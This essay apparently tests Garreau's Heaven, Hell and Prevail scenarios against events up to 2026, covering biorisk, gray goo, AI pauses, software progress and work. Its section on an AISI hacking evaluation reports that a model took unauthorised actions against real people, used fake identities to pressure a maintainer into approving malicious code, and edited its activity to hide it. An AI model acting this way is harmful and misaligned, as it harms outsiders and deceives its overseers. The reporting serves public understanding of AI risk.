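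AI could lower the barrier that has so far limited such attacks. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered 44% of difficult questions about laboratory work, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. But answering questions is easier than doing the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested 153 novices on a series of laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core sequence, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. AI users did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and models have improved a great deal since the trial.

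Some of the danger comes from specialised models that anyone can download. In October 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that removing hazardous material from the training data of models that work with proteins was effective, but that users could undo the effect with further training. The barrier to entry has therefore fallen but not disappeared, and Joy's claim about access is **partly met**.

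### Gray goo

Joy's fears about nanotechnology came from the engineer Eric Drexler. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined a microscopic machine that takes a thousand seconds to build a copy of itself. After ten hours, 36 doublings would produce more than 68 billion machines. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth if they did not run out of raw materials first. "Gray goo" was his name for replicators that escape control and consume living things.

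Drexler retreated from the idea before Garreau's book came out. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that nanotechnology did not need machines that could replicate on their own. They said a desktop factory with its working parts fixed in place could make the same products and could not escape. Drexler also said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". Also in 2004, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, judged self-replicating machines too far off to concern regulators.

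Nobody has built a self-replicating nanomachine since. *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman et al., 2021) describes what may be the nearest thing, clumps of frog cells that push loose cells together into new clumps. They need a dish that researchers have stocked with cells, and the process soon dies out. Joy's warning about gray goo can't be finally judged until about 2030, but it is easily the weakest part of his case. The main inventor of the idea had found a safer way to the same goal, so people could keep the technology and give up only the replicator.

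### An AI that attacked strangers

Joy's fear of machines has gained much more support. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing how well several models could hack into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In ten of them, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and an OpenAI model took the other two.

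In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, then created fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the change. One agent also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents followed.

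The conditions were unusual. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. It had also misconfigured some runs, wrongly indicating to the models that there was no legitimate solution, but similar behaviour occurred in runs with correct instructions. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the episode in simulation to test the defence that Mythos 5 thought everything was part of the exercise. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

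This supports Joy's view that serious harm can begin with ordinary, well-intentioned work. Nobody told the model to deceive anyone, and the people running the test were trying to make AI safer. The actions took place from 25 to 28 July, before an alert about unusual network traffic led staff to stop the runs within an hour.

The incident offers less support for his fear of runaway machines. The agents were pursuing their assigned task and did not try to break out of the secure test environment, and the institute describes no case of a model copying itself. The danger also did not come from a small group with nothing but knowledge. Training a leading AI model takes enormous numbers of scarce chips, so the industry resembles the nuclear one more than Joy expected, though a finished model is easy to copy. A human reviewer stopped the worst attack, but the institute warned that the margin was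 narrow in several cases. Joy's warning of an AI catastrophe by about 2030 **cannot be judged** yet.

### What 21 quiet years can show

Garreau's warning sign for Hell was terrible events "destroying large chunks of the human race or the biosphere, at an accelerating pace." This condition is **not met** for the human race. Covid-19 killed about 0.2% of the world's population in its first two years, by the WHO's estimate. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people, nearly 3% of the world's population at the time.

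The biosphere has fared worse. WWF's index of monitored wildlife populations shows an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2020. But habitat loss, hunting and fishing are far more important causes than GRIN technologies, so this half of the sign would have appeared even without the Hell scenario. Joy told Walker that environmental damage was a different kind of problem, the sum of many people's reasonable behaviour rather than a direct threat from individuals.

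The absence of a catastrophe is only weak evidence that Joy was wrong to worry. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of 21 years without a catastrophe is 0.99²¹, or about 81%. Someone who in 2005 thought a 1% yearly risk and no risk were equally likely should now put the chance of the 1% risk at about 45%. If the risk grows with technology, as Joy expected, the early years without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence against it.

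Long records can be much more informative. *Exaggerating the risks part 13 ord on biorisk* reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that the survival of humans and similar species rules out a natural extinction risk above 0.1% per century. At that rate, humanity would have had about a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 centuries. No comparable record exists for engineered viruses or advanced AI.

A sceptic can fairly reply that a warning no outcome could contradict isn't a forecast. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how people use technology, made a related complaint in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They recalled the 1950s, when futurists promised a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists foresaw nuclear apocalypse, each side waiting to say "I told you so." They blamed tunnel vision, which leaves out how society responds to a technology.

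The reply works against anyone who predicts Hell without giving a date, but less well against Garreau's version, which has one. If Hell meant a 10% risk of catastrophe each year from 2005, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been only 11%, so the years without a catastrophe already count heavily against a prediction that confident. Events can also disprove Joy's claims about access and defence before any catastrophe, and so far those claims have held up less well than his claim about replication.

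### What Joy did next

Kurzweil (2000) answered Joy's essay within months, arguing that the technologies were inevitable and calling for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishment. Joy seems to have moved some way towards this position. In Wired's *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003), he said he had written two manuscripts for a book. He said the first was a wake-up call that people no longer needed, and he was holding back the second because its prescriptions didn't satisfy him. Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today* noted that he also spoke in the interview of giving "the good guys a head start."

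In October 2005, a few months after Garreau had cast them as opponents, Joy and Kurzweil wrote an article in The New York Times condemning the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome and calling for a huge programme to develop defences against new viruses. By then Joy was a partner at the venture-capital firm Kleiner Perkins, which in 2006 announced a $200 million fund for pandemic preparedness and biodefence. He told Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, that he still wanted to limit access to dangerous information, but he was now also investing in the kind of defence that his essay had given up on.

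## Prevail: Lanier's case that people shape the outcome, tested by the book's own signs

Jaron Lanier agrees with Kurzweil that people probably can't stop radical evolution by wishing it away, and with Joy that The Curve could lead to mortal danger. He disagrees with both when they predict people's fate from the course of technology.

### Lanier's argument

Lanier doubts that anyone can measure the things that matter most. Engineers can measure a closed system such as a chip, but most of life is open-ended. In *Prevail* he asks whether the falling price of chips is making anyone smarter. He also points out that nobody has a unit for how sophisticated the US Constitution is, although it has worked since horse-drawn carriages.

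He also argues that people adapt to computers more than computers adapt to them. Callers to an airline's automated phone line learn which words it can handle and stop using the rest, and borrowers arrange their finances to raise their scores in a crude credit-scoring program. Lanier thought people make themselves stupid when they treat a computer as intelligent, and he worried about this kind of adaptation much more than about brain implants.

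Lanier measures progress by the connection ramp, the growth in the quantity, quality, variety and complexity of ways people connect. It starts with speech and runs through writing, drama, printing and the telephone to the internet. He preferred it to technical advance, which he thought reduced people to zeros and ones, and to moral improvement, which can end in holy wars. He looks for interesting group behaviour, and doesn't count new inventions as progress in themselves. One example is the 2001 protests in Manila, when crowds summoned by mobile phone helped drive President Joseph Estrada from office.

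Lanier holds that anything people can measure can't be very complex, yet he recommends the ramp because it rests on "a real measurable achievement", people understanding each other. He never says how to measure this understanding.

Reviewers often took Prevail for a compromise. Thompson called it a "middle-of-the-road perspective", and Bradley placed it somewhere between Heaven and Hell. Garreau rejects this reading in the chapter, where he describes the three men's ideas as a triangle, and rejected it again in 2015. This affects the scoring, because a mildly pleasant future that nobody chose would not confirm Prevail, but a very strange one could if people had steered towards it.

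### The nine signs

Garreau ends the chapter with nine early warning signs and a strict rule for reading them. People must succeed in practice at slowing changes they dislike or speeding up changes they want. Rhetoric doesn't count, and neither does moving the work to another part of the world.

| Group | Sign | Record to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Resistance to The Curve has an effect worldwide | Strong for heritable gene editing, slight for AI | Partly met |
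| Restraint | The world sees some enhancement technologies as worth slowing or stopping | Most countries with relevant policies ban heritable gene editing | Met |
| Restraint | Researchers stop work they think too dangerous | Some gave up mirror life; AI companies paused for weeks | Partly met |
| Restraint | Researchers decline funding for dangerous topics | A few cases, mainly mirror life | Partly met |
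| Restraint | Researchers decline money from troubling organisations, such as the military | Google left one project and others took it over | Not met |
| Slowdown | "Inevitable" technologies arrive late | True of enhanced bodies, false of AI | Partly met |
| Slowdown | Moore's Law fails at physical limits | Transistor counts double more slowly, but computing still gets cheaper | Partly met |
| Slowdown | Software holds back computing power | AI software has improved faster than hardware | Not met |
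| Social effect | Society does not develop in step with exponential technology | Work has changed far less than AI, so far | Partly met |

### Restraint in biology

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to protect them from HIV. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020) found relevant policies in 96 countries. Seventy-five of these countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though five of them allowed exceptions. None of the 96 explicitly permitted it.

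This is the best example of restraint since the book appeared, because He Jiankui had shown that a determined scientist could produce gene-edited babies. The restraint may not last. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that an American start-up, Preventive, had looked for places where it could legally work on embryo editing, including the United Arab Emirates. A ban that only sent the work abroad would fail Garreau's rule.

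Mirror life is a newer case. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A bacterium built from the opposite forms might escape immune systems and natural predators, which have evolved to recognise the usual ones. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala et al., 2024), 38 scientists asked researchers not to create such bacteria and funders not to pay for them. Kate Adamala, who had been working towards a mirror cell, stopped. However, the scientists were giving up something they thought was at least a decade away and that had no customers waiting for it.

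Refusing military money has had less effect. Thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let its contract lapse. Other contractors carried on the project, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Garreau's rule mentions work moving between continents, but the outcome is also unchanged when work moves between companies.

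### Restraint in AI

AI companies have more to lose by stopping. In August 2026, after the break-in by OpenAI's models, the company paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. 刘 (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that the pause lasted two weeks and that the largest planned run stayed on hold. Some readers suspected that companies could use safety to explain away a disappointing training run, which outsiders would struggle to detect. OpenAI later paused training again after its agents probed government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

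Anthropic delayed training its next model without an incident forcing it to. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had pushed back the first and largest stage by at least six weeks, to January, because it wanted better security and alignment first. StanislavKrym (2026) reposted the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than a hundred staff moved to safety work.

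The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long Anthropic's delay of one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of two to three days, though Lifland thought the forecasting model slightly underestimated the effect. The estimate is so small because Anthropic's other research continued.

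Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on better models. This should achieve more because the delay recurs with every model. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he was unimpressed by the new promise and judged it equivalent to slowing to 85 km/h.

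These measures go beyond rhetoric, because they slow the companies in a close race. But delays of days or weeks barely affect The Curve. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wrote that American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months. If that is right, a longer American pause could move the frontier to Asia, which is Garreau's example of a change that doesn't count.

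An agreement between the two governments could solve this problem, but so far they have agreed mainly to talk. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the two countries would also set up a channel for AI incidents. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Trump said "joint guardrails" were needed, without giving details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. The incident channel could help in a crisis, but the talks have not yet slowed AI development.

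### Moore's Law and late technologies

The transistor is running into physical limits, as predicted in the seventh sign. Some of its parts are now only a few dozen atoms wide, and in 2023 Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, said transistor counts were doubling closer to every three years. Yet computing power per dollar kept growing at about its old pace, by Kurzweil's figures, partly because designers turned to specialised chips such as the graphics processors that train AI. Moore's Law in its loose sense would therefore still have predicted the price of computing well.

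The evidence for the sign about late technologies is also mixed. The enhancement projects that Garreau saw at DARPA have mostly failed or remain experimental, so predictions about the law students of 2020 sound dated. AI, however, has exceeded most forecasts.

### The software dispute

Lanier thought software would hold everything else back. He called software's failure to follow Moore's Law the most important factor in the future of technology, and joked that its main benefit would be full employment, because everyone on Earth would have to work on a help desk. "Legacy code and bugs all get worse when code gets giant," he told Garreau, and he expected super-smart nanobots to run for only nanoseconds between crashes.

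Lanier's critics replied that engineers would soon stop writing software line by line and grow it instead, using techniques copied from nature. Vernor Vinge said that if people were still "plunking around with software in 2012 or 2015", it would be a really bad sign for anyone who expected the Singularity soon. The good signs would include large networks that learned from experience to coordinate difficult tasks, such as air traffic control.

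Kurzweil denied that software had stagnated. His company's speech-recognition program cost $5,000 in 1985 and recognized 1,000 words. By about 2000, a more accurate one cost $50 and recognized 100,000. The price per word fell ten-thousandfold in fifteen years, from $5 to a twentieth of a cent. But software would have improved less than sixfold in that time by his own rule of a doubling every six years. Most of the improvement in his example must have come from other causes, such as faster computers and a bigger market.

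In 2012, within the range of dates Vinge gave, a neural network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Training had adjusted millions of numbers inside the network until its answers improved, without anyone writing rules for what a dog looks like. This is close to the "grown" software that Lanier's critics had predicted.

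Even so, people still wrote almost all software by hand in 2015, and human controllers still direct air traffic today. Vinge's bad sign therefore appeared on schedule but was a poor guide to what came next. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies within about a decade.

Learned systems also improve much faster than Kurzweil's rule implied. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much ability developers get from a given amount of computing, rises about sixfold a year. The doubling time is

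12 months ÷ log₂ 6 ≈ 4.6 months

This is nearly four times as fast as the eighteen months Garreau used for hardware, and more than fifteen times as fast as Kurzweil's six years. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. But he also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

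Lanier was therefore wrong about the software that mattered most, and Kurzweil was right about the direction but far too cautious about the speed. Lanier's complaint about reliability holds up better. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. AI models also still fail unpredictably on questions that people find easy.

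### Work and The Curve

Work does not seem to have changed as dramatically as METR's time horizons, which suggests that society is not moving in step with AI. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and only 16% used it daily.

In software, a large technical gain can have a much smaller practical effect. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

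Some groups have been affected much more. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US had counted 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, and had named AI only as a possible cause.

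This uneven pattern resembles the fits and starts that Lanier expected. But Garreau's cultural lag of about a decade would produce the same pattern under any of the three scenarios, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. A gap between AI and society in 2026 is therefore only modest evidence for Prevail, while the same gap in the mid-2030s would be much stronger evidence.

### The connection ramp since 2005

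Social media greatly increased the quantity of human connection, but Bradley wrote in 2007 that real progress up the ramp would require something qualitatively different from what mobile phones and iPods offered. Lanier had already raised doubts in his essay *Digital Maoism* (2006), where he attacked the belief that a crowd is wiser than its members, using Wikipedia as his main example. In *Ten Arguments for Deleting Your Social Media Accounts Right Now* (2018), he argued that social media companies make money by helping advertisers change people's behaviour, and that this rewards whatever keeps users angry. He blamed the business model and still thought the internet could connect people well.

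Lanier's ramp counts links between humans, so time spent confiding in an AI companion is not progress by his measure. A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, as 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. This doesn't show that chatbots are replacing friends, because lonely people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot, and about 93% of those surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship.

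Lanier's 2023 New Yorker essay *There Is No A.I.* describes AI as a form of social collaboration, because a language model recombines what people have written. He wanted companies to trace the people whose work most influenced an answer and to credit or pay them. On this view, AI could become a step up the ramp, but only if it made those people visible to one another, which current chatbots generally don't do.

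### Garreau's second curve

Lanier described a gradual ramp in human connection and told Garreau, "I am not saying it's accelerating." But in his 2015 essay for Stratfor, Garreau looked for an exponential increase in the ways people connect. He hoped that bottom-up human responses were growing as fast as the challenges people faced.

Garreau had a good reason to change the claim. If technology and cooperation both start at 1, and every two years technology doubles while cooperation gains 1, then after twenty years technology stands at 1,024 and cooperation at 11. Garreau worried about this widening gap, and said that legislatures and universities working at their usual pace could not close it. Lanier could reply that the comparison is meaningless, since he denies that technology's social impact accelerates with the technology itself. But if the dangers do accelerate, steady gains in cooperation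 aren't enough, and Prevail needs cooperation to grow exponentially too.

Garreau's evidence for the second curve was mostly historical. Printing with movable type, from about 1450, led to the Renaissance, the Enlightenment and modern science, and no king had planned it. The example is encouraging about what people can do together, but not about how quickly they can do it, because the Enlightenment came more than two centuries after the press. His newer examples included eBay and Wikipedia, which Lanier had criticised nine years earlier. He also included Twitter, if it had helped to overthrow tyrants in the Middle East. By 2015, Egypt was back under a military strongman, and Syria, Libya and Yemen were at war.

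The response to AI in 2026 was faster. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. OpenAI's first pause followed in August and the US-China dialogue in September. This is the kind of bottom-up movement Garreau hoped for, but the signatories said the world still lacked the tools to slow automated AI research. Amodei describes political institutions as slow, comparing them to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

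### If technology had merely stalled

Three of the nine signs (late technologies, a broken Moore's Law and hopeless software) could result from difficult physics or bad code, without anyone choosing them. Such a stall would weaken the case for the Heaven and Hell scenarios, which both depend on The Curve, but it would not show that people can shape the outcome.

Garreau's best defence is that people cause many delays. In *Prevail* he lists reasons forecasts fail. Some projects, such as fusion power, turned out to be more complicated than they sounded, but others failed because of people. Bad experience turned the public against new nuclear power stations, and the paperless office never arrived because its inventors misunderstood how people behave.

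A delay should therefore count towards Prevail only when human decisions caused it. Regrowing human limbs fails this test, because nobody knows how to do it. The pain drug tanezumab partly passes, since the FDA's advisers decided that its benefits did not justify the joint damage it caused. Heritable gene editing passes most clearly, because governments chose to enforce and extend their bans after He Jiankui had used it to produce children.
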